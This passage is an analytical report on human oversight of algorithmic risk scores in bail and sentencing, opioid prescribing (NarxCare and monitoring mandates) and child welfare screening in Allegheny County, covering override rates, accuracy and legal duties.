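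A more advanced model would not necessarily have worked better. Pennsylvania's parole board has used a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It is the only real use of advanced machine learning in crime risk assessment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify. The board began receiving the model's forecasts in 2013, and it released roughly the same proportion of prisoners whether or not it had them.

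### New Jersey's duty to explain

New Jersey's Criminal Justice Reform Act, which took effect in January 2017, goes further than either of these laws. Judges must consider a risk assessment, for which the state uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and the pretrial agency's recommendation on release conditions. A judge whose release order goes against the recommendation must explain why in the order, whether the judge drops a recommended curfew or adds electronic monitoring. To hold someone without release, the judge needs a motion from the prosecutor and must make written findings.

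The number of people in New Jersey's jails awaiting trial fell from almost 9,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. The Act that required judges to explain their decisions also nearly ended money bail, so jail numbers might have fallen without the duty to explain. Virginia had no such duty for its score and little changed there, but the two states differ in other ways too. New Jersey gives judges a structured framework for moving from score to decision. Stevenson and Doleac also suggest that the way judges are chosen may matter. New Jersey's judges are appointed by the governor, and two successive governors had championed the reform, while Kentucky's judges are elected and Virginia's need the legislature's approval for another term. No published evaluation appears to have separated the effect of the duty to explain from the effects of New Jersey's other changes.

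The closest evidence is Virginia's survey, which asked judges about such a rule. Six in ten expected that judges would grant more low-risk offenders an alternative if they had to write down a reason for refusing. Two thirds opposed the rule, and several complained about the time it would take, which one put at three to ten minutes per case. The prediction that judges would grant more alternatives is plausible, but it assumes that writing a reason takes some effort. When Kentucky's Supreme Court ordered judges in 2013 to put their reasons for cash bail in writing, some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger."

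### The randomized trial in Dane County

In a before-and-after comparison, the effect of some other change can always be mistaken for the effect of the score. The Dane County trial avoided this problem by randomizing whether the judge received the PSA and its recommendation before the bail hearing in 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, the county's name for release on recognizance. No rule required the judge to follow the recommendation.

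In their first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues later published case counts that show why this is compatible with the small rise in agreement they measured.

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see the PSA | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
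|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

With the PSA, the judge demanded cash bail slightly more often when it recommended cash and slightly less often when it did not. These shifts cancelled out, so about a quarter of defendants faced cash bail with or without the PSA. When the judge saw the PSA and overrode it, 70% of the overrides were more lenient than its recommendation. The first analysis also found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated risky, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

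It is harder to establish whether the decisions improved, because of the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the lottery to get around it. Suppose that each half of a trial contains 1,000 people. Without the score, the judge gives 700 of them signature bonds, and 600 of those behave. With the score, the judge gives 720 of them signature bonds, and 625 of those behave. Let G be the number of people in each half who would behave on a signature bond. G is unknown, but the lottery makes it roughly equal in the two halves. The judge has demanded cash needlessly from G − 600 people in the first half and G − 625 in the second, so the score has spared 25 people an unnecessary demand for cash, whatever G is.

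In the real trial, the judge made about as many mistakes with the PSA as without it. The trial never used the PSA alone to decide cases, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the best and worst results it might have had. Even so, the PSA alone did significantly worse than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime. A large language model they tried in the judge's place also did worse. They offer these interim figures as an illustration of their method.

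### How good are the overrides?

When the judge in Dane County and the PSA disagreed, the judge was therefore right more often than not about missed court dates and violent crime. Angelova and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. They studied bail decisions in one American city, where cases reach judges more or less at random. This let them test whether the people a judge released behaved better than those an algorithm would have released, had it released the same number.

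The two results conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases fixed, so their comparison tests only how well a judge ranks defendants. Dane County's comparison also tests how strict the recommendations are. The PSA there recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, while the judge required it in a quarter. A stricter rule will tend to impose cash bail on more people who would have returned to court anyway. The county set this strictness when it wrote its framework for turning scores into recommendations. A judge could therefore be worse than a score at ranking defendants and still be right to reject many of the recommendations based on it.

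The successful 10% seem to have made better use of information the algorithm did not have. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers collected further details from case files, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant lived out of state. The better judges were less likely to release people who faced violent charges involving an adult victim or whose cases had aggravating features. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor guide to how a defendant will behave. This is the best evidence that human discretion can add something to a score, but the study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people.

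Some overrides had little to do with the defendant. Esthappan also reports that the study found judges more likely to override the score in favor of harsher treatment after a shocking local event, such as when someone a court had released in an unrelated case was arrested for a violent crime.

### Using the score when it suits

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023. Pretrial hearings there usually took about five minutes, and judges often received the file as the clerk called the case. Few judges consistently followed or ignored the score, and most used it only when it helped them.

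A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with having a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score rested on a long and old criminal record. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the score left out. Both overrides look like oversight because they respond to something specific the score had missed or overvalued, but nobody knows whether they made the predictions more accurate.

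Other uses were more political. A Judge Hall admitted citing the score to justify releasing someone whom a victim wanted locked up. Many of the hearings Esthappan observed opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it, then gave a moral assessment of the case. Judges are immune from lawsuits over such rulings, but they feared the local newspaper, and in two of the four courts they faced reelection. As Albright's model would predict, only lenient departures from the score carried a political risk. Esthappan concludes that scores widen judges' discretion, because they offer another respectable reason for what a judge already wants to do. The study rests mainly on what judges said, and does not measure how often these uses of the score changed an outcome.

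Pretrial officers use risk scores selectively before the scores reach the judge. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, most of them in Virginia, where officers complete a different checklist from the one used at sentencing. An officer who disagrees with the checklist's recommendation may enter a different one with a short written justification. State guidelines limit these overrides to 15% of recommendations, so an officer who disagrees with 20 out of 100 may override only 15.

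Riley found that officers had other ways to get the result they wanted. They could describe aggravating or mitigating facts to the court without recording an override, or they could change the answers used to calculate the score. One officer said that when a defendant was on the edge of a recommendation, "I will go back and play with it" to see whether a different answer about work or drugs would change the result. The rules are loose enough to allow this, and two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a defendant needed 20 or 30 hours of work a week to count as employed. The PSA requires no interview, but someone still has to decide which local offenses count as violent, and counties in one state decided this differently.

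This makes the official figures for agreement less reliable. If an officer changes an answer so that the recommendation goes from release to detention, and the judge then detains the defendant, the records show that the judge followed the score. But the officer had overridden the score where neither the judge nor the defense could see it.

Fear of blame also influenced officers. One opposed release for anyone facing a rape charge, whatever the checklist recommended, so that a later crime would not "come back on" the agency. The officer preferred to override the computer and "let the judge override me." After prosecutors blamed officers personally for the recommendations, another agency printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was automatic and reflected nobody's opinion. The 15% limit seems to have been less strict in practice than as written. One officer who overrode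 freely said the state had questioned him about it but never punished him.

### What State v. Loomis requires

The leading American judgment on these scores, State v. Loomis (2016), limits how much judges may rely on them. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. At sentencing, the judge mentioned that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, had rated him high risk. Loomis argued that this violated due process because the company kept its formula secret and he could not challenge it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but set conditions for using such scores.

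A court may not use the score to decide whether to incarcerate someone or for how long. It may consider the score when deciding whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community, but the score must not be the determining factor. The judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score must include written warnings that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders as riskier than they are, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The Chief Justice wrote separately that a court may consider the score but may not rely on it.

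New Jersey requires judges to explain departures from the recommendation, which makes overriding it more work. Wisconsin instead requires judges who use the score to give independent grounds for the sentence, even if they agree with the score. The Wisconsin rule is better suited to preventing deference, but it is easy to satisfy because judges can always cite the offense and usually a criminal record. Loomis lost partly because his judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The judgment also does not require anyone to check whether a particular score is correct. Judges receive warnings that scores can be wrong in general, but these give them little help in identifying which scores are wrong.

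### Ignoring a score and checking it

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two practical reasons for letting a human override a rule or algorithm: the data may contain errors, or the case may have unusual features that make the result unreliable. Both reasons depend on the person having looked at the score and having some idea of what went into it. A Pennsylvania judge who can't find the box on the form can't notice a mistake, despite still having full power to decide.

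Override data don't always show whether a judge checks the score carefully or never reads it. Suppose that a score is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and that a judge who never reads it gets 80% of cases right, whether or not the score does. The judge will contradict the score in 16 of the 20 cases where it is wrong and in 16 of the 80 where it is right. An observer who sees the judge override 80% of the bad scores and only 20% of the good ones might well infer careful checking.

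Ignoring the score is arguably still a safeguard. A defendant with a mistaken score is as safe with a good judge who ignores it as with one who catches the mistake, and possibly safer, because the score can't influence a judge who hasn't read it. If the law's only purpose is to ensure that a person makes the decision, a judge who ignores the score fulfills it.

Human oversight needs more than the freedom to disregard a score, because that freedom protects a defendant only as well as the judge's own judgment does. If a clerk has entered another man's conviction in the defendant's record, the error will distort the score and mislead the judge, and only someone who asks why the score is so high is likely to find it. A judge who simply disregards the score also leaves the fault in place for the next defendant, because nobody has learned of it.

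Judges may also stop disregarding scores when they are short of time. Judge Brown, whom Esthappan interviewed, said that when a score is high he looks for what produced it and then decides whether he agrees, which is a full check. He also said that when he has just run into court and has no time to read the file, he turns to the page with the score.

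## Opioid prescribing: compulsory database checks and the NarxCare score

Statutes and regulations in most US states require doctors who prescribe opioids to look the patient up in a prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP), a state database of dispensed controlled drugs. The screen that opens often displays a risk score. These scores come from a percentile formula and a logistic regression. They would be harder to miss than Pennsylvania's sentencing risk score, which a judge can go years without noticing.

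States made the check compulsory because only a small fraction of doctors and pharmacists used the databases voluntarily, according to *Prescription drug monitoring programs use mandates and prescription stimulant and depressant quantities* (2023). The records can reveal "doctor shopping", in which a patient collects the same drug from several doctors at once. NarxCare, a product of the Kentucky company Bamboo Health, adds scores to the records. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that NarxCare is in 52 of the country's 54 monitoring programs, while *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) reports statewide integration in over 20 states.

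### What the law compels

California requires prescribers to consult its database before first prescribing a Schedule II, III or IV drug, which include most opioids and sedatives, and at least every six months while the treatment lasts. PDMP TTAC's *Mandatory PDMP Use* (2024), a state-by-state list from a technical assistance center for these programs, lists the exceptions, which cover drugs that staff administer inside a hospital or clinic, terminally ill patients, and supplies of up to seven days after surgery or from an emergency department. Prescribers may also skip the check if it would delay treatment and harm the patient, but they may then prescribe no more than seven days' supply. Under the state's Health and Safety Code, a prescriber who fails to consult the database faces referral to the licensing board for administrative sanctions, but the code does not give patients a right to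 sue over the failure.

In Colorado, the duty to check the database begins later, before the second fill of an opioid. Prescribers must also check before prescribing a benzodiazepine, a common type of sedative. The opioid rule exempts cancer pain, hospice care, inpatients, single doses for a test or procedure, and surgical pain that doctors expect to last more than 14 days. A breach does not give anyone a right to sue or by itself prove negligence, and compliance is not a complete defense.

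Neither law mentions a score, and neither does any other rule that PDMP TTAC lists for the eight states from Alabama to Delaware. Arizona imposes a duty to "obtain" a report, and Alaska imposes a duty to review the information. Delaware goes furthest by requiring a prescriber who suspects that a patient wants a drug for nonmedical reasons to review the report "to assess whether the prescription for the controlled substance is necessary." Delaware also requires a risk assessment for chronic pain patients, but as a separate step from the database query.

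Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) says that opening the records through NarxCare can satisfy a state's mandate, and that each state's PDMP administrator decides which panels appear on the screen. A doctor who uses NarxCare to make the check the legislature requires will therefore see a score only if the administrator has chosen to display it.

### How NarxCare calculates its scores

A NarxCare report shows a patient's prescriptions as colored bars on a timeline, with lists of the doctors and pharmacies involved. It also gives three-digit "Narx Scores" for narcotics (meaning opioids), sedatives and stimulants. The first two digits of each score come from a formula that compares the patient with everyone else in the state's database, and the last is the number of active prescriptions of that type.

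The opioid formula measures the number of prescribers, the number of pharmacies, the total dose, and the number of days on which prescriptions from different prescribers overlapped. It measures each over the last two months, six months, one year and two years, so recent prescriptions weigh more. It converts each measurement to a rank from 0 to 99, averages the ranks across the four periods, and then takes a weighted average of the results. The manual's worked example is a patient who had seen six prescribers and four pharmacies in the last 60 days. The last column of the table uses the manual's sample conversion tables to show the result if the same patient had received the same dose from one prescriber and one pharmacy.

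| Measure | Weight | Average rank in the manual's example | Average rank with one prescriber and one pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 1 | 77 | 11 |
| Pharmacies | 1 | 61 | 16 |
| Opioid dose | 3 | 84 | 84 |
| Sedative dose | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping days | 2 | 57 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 63 | 35 |

With two active prescriptions, the patient's score was 632. Only about 1% of patients score 600 or more. The same drugs from a single doctor would have produced a score of about 350, which is in the range the manual describes as normal for someone taking large amounts under proper supervision. The dose averaged about 27 morphine milligram equivalents a day (a common scale for comparing opioids), or between five and six standard hydrocodone tablets, which is not especially large.

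A separate overdose risk score, which also runs from 000 to 999, measures how closely a patient resembles people who died of an unintentional overdose. Bamboo fitted a logistic regression to data on more than 5,000 such deaths in a Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016 and on 500,000 other patients. A history of medication for opioid addiction carries 30% of the weight. "High-risk" prescriptions in the past year carry 19%, being male 16%, and the number of pharmacies 10%. Age, overlapping prescriptions and some minor measures make up the rest.

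Buprenorphine, a standard treatment for opioid addiction, counts under both of the most heavily weighted headings, so a patient who starts treatment can expect a higher score. The manual gives the example of a 56-year-old man whose only prescription in the past year was for testosterone. He scores 320 because of his age and sex. It is hard to see why age and sex carry so much weight in the model, since the manual also says that Bamboo matched the people who died with others of the same age and sex, which is supposed to remove such differences from the data.

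The manual repeatedly warns against using the scores as the "sole justification" for providing or refusing a drug. It describes the overdose score as a measure of resemblance, not a prediction of whether a patient will die. It recommends no action for any score, so strictly speaking a doctor has nothing to override. Earlier documents were less consistent. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found that marketing material presented the overdose score as a way of "raising awareness", while user guides recommended particular actions for particular score ranges.

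### How often the scores are wrong

Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of the opioid Narx Score in 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana, in collaboration with the largest American PDMP vendor. They compared the score with patients' answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire about drug use. Agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Their *CTN-0138* describes a follow-up trial.

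*Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023) reports 17% false positives and 13% false negatives. If these are shares of all patients, as the low kappa suggests, the score misclassified about three people in ten. It most often wrongly flagged patients who had severe pain or were widowed, retired, disabled or on leave from work. The questionnaire also relies on what patients admit to a researcher, and does not record who later overdosed.

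For the overdose score, Bamboo reports a precision of 77% in its training data, meaning that 77% of the people the model flagged had died. That would be remarkable for so rare an event. But precision depends on how many deaths the test group contains. With D people who died and N who did not,

precision = (recall × D) / (recall × D + (1 − specificity) × N).

Recall is the share of deaths that the model flagged (71%), and specificity is the share of survivors that it correctly did not flag (79%). In a group with equal numbers of deaths and survivors, precision would be 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.21), or 77%. Bamboo therefore seems to have calculated its figure for a group in which half the patients died. Its training data had about 100 survivors for every death. At that ratio, precision falls to about 3%, so about 97 of every 100 flagged patients would not have died of an overdose.

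The same arithmetic applies to the most recent criticism. Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the overdose score from Bamboo's published description, using California's PDMP and a large set of insurance claims. Their models' precision ranged from 1% to 32%, against a benchmark of 75%. They suggest that Bamboo may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that information about the outcome leaked into its training data. They also caution that they had to predict different outcomes, such as starting addiction treatment. Those outcomes occurred in about 1% of patients in the PDMP data and about one in nine in the claims data. At those rates, a model with exactly the recall and specificity that Bamboo reports would have had a precision of about 3% and 30%, respectively. The low frequency of the outcomes may therefore explain most of the gap, without any undisclosed inputs or processing.

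Bamboo's own test in a second state is more damaging to the score. In the state that supplied the training data, patients scoring 500 to 599 had 182 times the odds of death of those scoring below 200, and patients scoring 800 or more had 841 times the odds. In the second state, the ratios were 3.8 for scores of 200 to 299 and only 4.8 for all scores of 500 or above. On these figures, the score separated patients below 200 from the rest but hardly distinguished among the rest. The 4.8 estimate is rough because only about 30 of the deaths were in the top group, but its confidence interval ends at 8.7, far below 182.

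McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies of the overdose score, all in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. These suggested that it predicts about as well as simpler lists of warning signs. Nobody had tested whether using it helps patients. The Veterans Health Administration, by contrast, used randomized designs to study what happened when staff acted on the results of STORM, its own model for overdose and suicide risk. It also checked the model on more than 1.1 million patients, nearly all the veterans to whom it had prescribed opioids in 2010.

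### Distance, doctors and pharmacies

In *Dosing Discrimination*, the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva argues that NarxCare's inputs treat the ordinary consequences of poverty and illness as signs of drug misuse. Patients without insurance pay cash, those in rural areas with few doctors travel a long way for prescriptions, and those with complicated diseases see several specialists. Oliva lists distance, payment method, number of prescribers, and criminal and sexual trauma histories among the risk indicators, and expects them to inflate scores for poor, rural, Black and female patients in particular.

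Bamboo's manual lists every input to both kinds of score, and distance, payment method, and criminal or trauma history are not among them. It says that all the data come from state PDMPs, where the doctor can see the same records. The objection about distance, at least, is therefore wrong about the formula Bamboo now publishes. The disagreement may partly reflect a change over time, because a state user guide from May 2020, which Buonora and colleagues cite, said that the platform would bring in data from outside the PDMP.

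The objection about the number of prescribers still applies. Prescribers, pharmacies and overlaps between prescribers account for half the weight in the opioid score, and in the worked example they raised the patient's score from about 350 to 632. Buonora and colleagues cite a study in which 20% of the patients who met a standard definition of doctor and pharmacy shopping had cancer. The manual describes a man with back pain, 17 prescribers in a year and a score of 671, who may attend a clinic with many doctors or depend on urgent care. It advises the doctor to look at the details and ask. This is reasonable advice, but it relies on doctors having time to correct for a known weakness in the score.

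Oliva also argues that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has the power to regulate these scores as medical devices. Buonora and colleagues read the agency's 2022 guidance the same way. A petition asked the FDA to take NarxCare off the market, but the agency rejected it on procedural grounds, Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that the software still bypasses review before sale.

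### Hassle and information

A compulsory check can reduce prescribing in two ways. The doctor may learn something from the record, such as that the patient filled the same prescription last week, or may decide that a borderline prescription isn't worth the trouble of logging in. Economists call these effects information and hassle. Information should affect the patients whose records look worrying, but hassle can reduce prescribing to any patient, whatever the record shows.

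Kentucky is once more the test case. Since July 2012, a year after its bail reform, the state has required prescribers to register with its PDMP and query it before prescribing controlled drugs. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2024), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, used this law to separate the two effects. Patients who have not been taking opioids make the separation possible. Their records contain no opioid history to alarm anyone, so if doctors prescribe less to them after the mandate, hassle is the likely reason. Patients with a history are subject to both effects, and the difference between the two groups gives an estimate of what the information did:

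effect of information = change for patients with a history − change for patients without one.

As an invented example, suppose prescribing falls by 8% for new patients and 12% for patients with a history. The hassle of checking the database then accounts for 8 of those 12 points, and the information found there accounts for 4.

In Kentucky, prescribing fell for both groups. Information clearly mattered, but the hassle of checking the database explained more than half of the total decline, according to the study's 2020 version. The hassle deterred doctors somewhat selectively, since they kept prescribing to the patients who stood to benefit most. The extra minutes seem to have made them drop prescriptions they had been lukewarm about.

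The method has two weaknesses. A clean record can reassure a doctor, which would raise prescribing to new patients and make the effect of hassle look smaller than it is. Doctors may also prescribe less to everybody because they know the state is watching, and the comparison would include that drop in the effect of hassle. The scope of a law also seems to matter. Ukert and Polsky (2023), using insurance data from several states, found that only the broadest mandates reduced opioid prescribing after emergency visits.

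The Kentucky result is about searching records, so it can't be assumed to hold for a score. Bamboo can deliver NarxCare inside the patient's electronic chart, which removes much of the hassle of checking. If that hassle was the main reason mandates worked, a quicker check should reduce prescribing less, unless the score itself influences prescribers.

### Twenty tablets

Doctors can also avoid a mandate by using its exemptions. Shenoy, Wagner and colleagues (2021) found signs of this in *Assessment of Postoperative Opioid Prescriptions Before and After Implementation*, a study of 93,760 surgical patients at 24 hospitals in northern California. When the state's mandate took effect in October 2018, the hospitals added an alert to their medical records. A surgeon prescribing opioids had to follow a link to the state database, log in separately and enter the patient's details again. The law at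 that time exempted supplies of up to five days after surgery, and a surgeon could tick a box to say the exemption applied.

A five-day supply at one tablet every six hours is 20 tablets. In the quarter when the mandate began, the median prescription fell to exactly 20 tablets after gallbladder removal, the most common general surgery operation, and from 30 to 20 after cesarean delivery.

However, the median opioid dose for women who had cesareans stayed at 150 morphine milligram equivalents. Their doctors had complied with the law and avoided the database, but many had switched from hydrocodone to oxycodone, which is 1.5 times as strong. Twenty 5-milligram tablets of oxycodone (20 × 5 × 1.5) provide the same 150 equivalents as thirty 5-milligram tablets of hydrocodone.

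Across all operations, the mandate did coincide with a reduction in doses. After allowing for a decline already under way, average doses fell that quarter by 5% in general surgery, 12% in obstetrics and gynecology, and 10% in orthopedics. Shenoy and colleagues estimate that the hospitals put over 100,000 fewer tablets into circulation in the first five quarters. They cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the alert, and they suspect that part of the reduction came from surgeons avoiding the interruption. This can be checked because California's exemption now runs to seven days. If surgeons were prescribing to stay within the exemption, their prescriptions should since have risen toward 28 tablets.

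The usual measures of oversight don't capture this kind of avoidance. A surgeon who prescribes 20 tablets to skip the check never sees the record, and so neither defers to it nor overrides it.

### Does the score itself change what people do?

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of displaying a NarxCare score. The trial that Cochran and colleagues describe will come closest. It randomly assigns 40 Ohio pharmacies to a new alert and 40 to usual care, and aims to enroll about 6,600 patients. The alert notifies the pharmacist when a patient with a moderate or high opioid score is due to collect a prescription, and the pharmacist then asks them a short set of questions to confirm the risk. Patients whose answers show low risk are asked about their pain and can receive information about other ways to manage it. The rest get a brief counseling session and an offer of naloxone,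 which reverses overdoses. Those at high risk also get a referral to their own doctor.

The questions are a sensible safeguard because they give the pharmacist evidence other than the score. But the trial tests the whole package, so it can't isolate the effect of the score. Its measure of success is also awkward, because a patient counts as a success if his risk category falls within 180 days, and that category depends on the drugs he has collected. If his doctor stops prescribing them, his score will drop whether or not he is better off.

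### Who takes the blame

Many monitoring statutes protect prescribers and others who use the data in good faith from civil liability, and under Colorado's rule a missed query is not in itself negligence. These provisions protect the search more than the prescription that follows. If the patient overdoses, a court can still ask whether a competent doctor would have prescribed the drug after seeing that record, and Colorado's law expressly provides that having made the query does not settle the matter. The later section on malpractice covers how jurors treat a doctor who departs from a machine's advice.

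Licensing boards can act against a prescriber even if no patient was injured. In Arkansas, if PDMP data appear to show misuse, the health department sends quarterly reports to the prescribers and pharmacists involved. If the pattern continues for 12 months, the department reports them to their licensing boards. Oliva notes that the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) also searches PDMP data for suspicious prescribing. The DEA can suspend or revoke the registration that a doctor needs to prescribe controlled drugs.

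Criminal prosecution is the most frightening possibility, although the Supreme Court made conviction harder in Ruan v. United States (2022). Federal law permits a doctor to prescribe a controlled drug only for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. Xiulu Ruan, a pain doctor in Alabama, argued that he had believed his prescriptions met that standard. The Court held that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a doctor knew the prescriptions were unauthorized, or intended them to be, so an honest mistake is not a crime, even if it is a bad one. But the Court added that the more unreasonable a belief is, the more readily a jury may conclude that the doctor did not hold it. A prosecutor could plausibly cite a high score on the doctor's screen as evidence of this, even though Bamboo states in its manual that the overdose score is not meant for law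 enforcement. The ruling also does not change the powers of licensing boards, the DEA's power over registrations or the risk of malpractice suits.

Pharmacists also face legal risk. Federal rules give them a "corresponding responsibility" for the prescriptions they fill, and Cochran and colleagues describe lawsuits over excessive dispensing that ended in large financial penalties and court orders for pharmacies.

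Refusing to prescribe carries much less risk for the doctor. Suppose a doctor prescribes to a patient with a score of 632, and the patient later dies of an overdose. The PDMP lists the prescription under the doctor's name, and the chart may show that the doctor saw the score. If the doctor had refused, the PDMP would have no entry, because it records only dispensed drugs. Nothing in it would connect the doctor to the outcome if the patient then spent a year in pain, or bought fentanyl on the street and died. The patient could in principle sue over the refusal, but such claims seem to be rare. The patient would have to show that a competent doctor would have prescribed and that the refusal caused harm, and pain is hard to measure.

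Albright's model of bail judges rests on the same asymmetry, but the asymmetry is greater for the doctor because no panel on a NarxCare screen recommends treating the pain, whereas the Kentucky judge had a statute recommending release.

### Patients refused or cut off

There is good evidence that many patients have lost access to opioids, and that this can be dangerous. Buonora and colleagues cite studies showing that clinicians have abruptly reduced or stopped long-term prescriptions, even after Ruan, and that patients who take opioids find it harder to get a primary care doctor. Forced reductions and abandonment by a doctor are associated with a higher risk of overdose. *Opioid deprescribing*, a 2025 review, reports that mandates make monitoring programs more effective, but that research has also linked the programs to more heroin overdoses and undertreated pain. Olinger's *Pain patients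 caught in the crossfire of US opioid policies, experts say* reported in June 2026 that doctors and advocates blamed government rules for leaving some chronic pain patients without relief.

It is less certain how much of this the scores have caused. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in which some providers used PDMP data as a reason to refuse treatment or dismiss patients, and infer that "we should expect" some to use the overdose score in the same way. Oliva goes further, stating that research demonstrates that risk scoring coerces clinicians into cutting patients off. The direct evidence about scores is mostly journalists' accounts of individual patients. These accounts establish that this has happened to some people, but not how often, or whether the same doctors would have refused after reading the prescription list without a score. Prescribing guidelines, fear of the DEA and the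 mandates themselves also pushed doctors towards refusing.

State administrators could test whether NarxCare scores affect how many patients lose their treatment. They already decide whether prescribers see the scores, so they could hide them in some clinics for six months, leave the prescription records visible, and compare the results with those from clinics that still show the scores.

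## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County and Colorado

Researchers have studied the scores that child welfare agencies use to decide which reports to investigate by showing them to some staff and hiding them from others. No published study has done this with NarxCare scores and doctors. Child welfare agencies also differ in how strongly they press staff to follow a score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the county sends an investigator when a score is very high unless a supervisor overrides this default. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers look at a similar score, but it sets no default.

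Both tools come from agency policy, not statute. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that Pennsylvania law requires a county to investigate every report of child abuse but lets it decide what to do about reports of neglect, truancy or parental drug use. The tool is for these discretionary reports, which made up 79% of the county's total in 2017. County rules require hotline staff to generate the score before they finalize a decision. Douglas County told teams with access to its score to open it before making their final decision.

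### How Allegheny turns records into a score

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since August 2016, draws on linked records from 21 sources, including child welfare files, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. Hotline staff could already read these records, but had trouble making sense of them during a call. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), before the tool was introduced, staff declined to investigate one in four of the children the model rated highest-risk, while investigating 48% of the lowest-risk cases.

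The first version used two logistic regressions. One estimated the chance that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not. The software converted each probability into a rank from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest rank any child in the household received from either model. If a child ranked 15 for another report and 17 for removal, and no sibling ranked higher, the screener saw 17.

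A second version replaced it in November 2018. It uses LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and predicts only removal. The county stopped predicting further reports partly because it had found that the chance of another report was not closely related to serious abuse. Racial imbalance is also widest at the reporting stage, so a model that predicts reports will tend to give Black children higher scores. Hotline staff influenced the change too, because high scores from the model that predicted reports often did not match the cases they thought worth investigating. At their request, the county added the current allegation to the inputs.

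The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm. The score is actually the likelihood that a judge will order the child's removal, which is used as a stand-in for harm. The county considers removal reasonably independent of its staff because a judge decides and every party has a lawyer, though the agency seeks the removal. Hospital records give some support for using removal as a stand-in. Of the children whom the tool's first version ranked 20 for removal, 0.65% had a hospital visit for a self-inflicted injury, compared with 0.03% of those it ranked 1.

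### The default and its overrides

Under the first version, the "mandatory screen-in" label depended only on whether the removal rank reached 18, so a family could have a displayed score of 20 and no label. The county set the threshold to catch as many children as possible who were at risk of fatal or near-fatal injury. To override the default, a supervisor had to justify the decision in writing, and the county documented and reviewed these overrides.

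The second version renamed this default the "high-risk protocol" and limited it to households with a child under 16. It also added a "low-risk protocol", under which the default is not to investigate. At first, this covered households that scored below 11 and whose children were all at least 12. By April 2024, according to an Allegheny County Department of Human Services summary of research on such tools, it covered scores up to 12 and children aged 7 or older. Screeners now see the protocol's name in these cases instead of a number, so they cannot tell an 18 from a 20. The investigator never sees the score.

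Supervisors have often overridden the high-risk default. In the tool's first full year, staff investigated 63% of the referrals with the "mandatory" label. From December 2016 to November 2018, they investigated 61% and overrode the label in the other 39%.

| Score category | Share investigated | Share of those investigated that the county accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 31% | 35% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
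| High | 47% | 41% |
| "Mandatory" | 61% | 45% |
| No score | 23% | 29% |

The last column suggests that staff had relevant information that the score did not include. Low-scoring families whom they chose to investigate needed services almost as often as medium-scoring families. If the score had included everything relevant, the difference between the "mandatory" and low categories should have been much larger.

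The county attributes many of the overrides to the kind of family involved. The children were often older, and staff did not see the reports as abuse or neglect, but a long history with the agency had raised the score. The second version required a child under 16, so it must have taken some of these families out of the default.

It is less clear how much the default changed staff decisions. Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that its "nudges" had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model". De-Arteaga and colleagues applied the model to calls from before its launch and found that staff had investigated 58% of the referrals that would have received the label. After the launch, staff investigated 71% of such referrals. By the formula for the switch fraction, staff investigated about 31% of the labeled referrals they would otherwise have dismissed, which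 looks like more than a minimal change.

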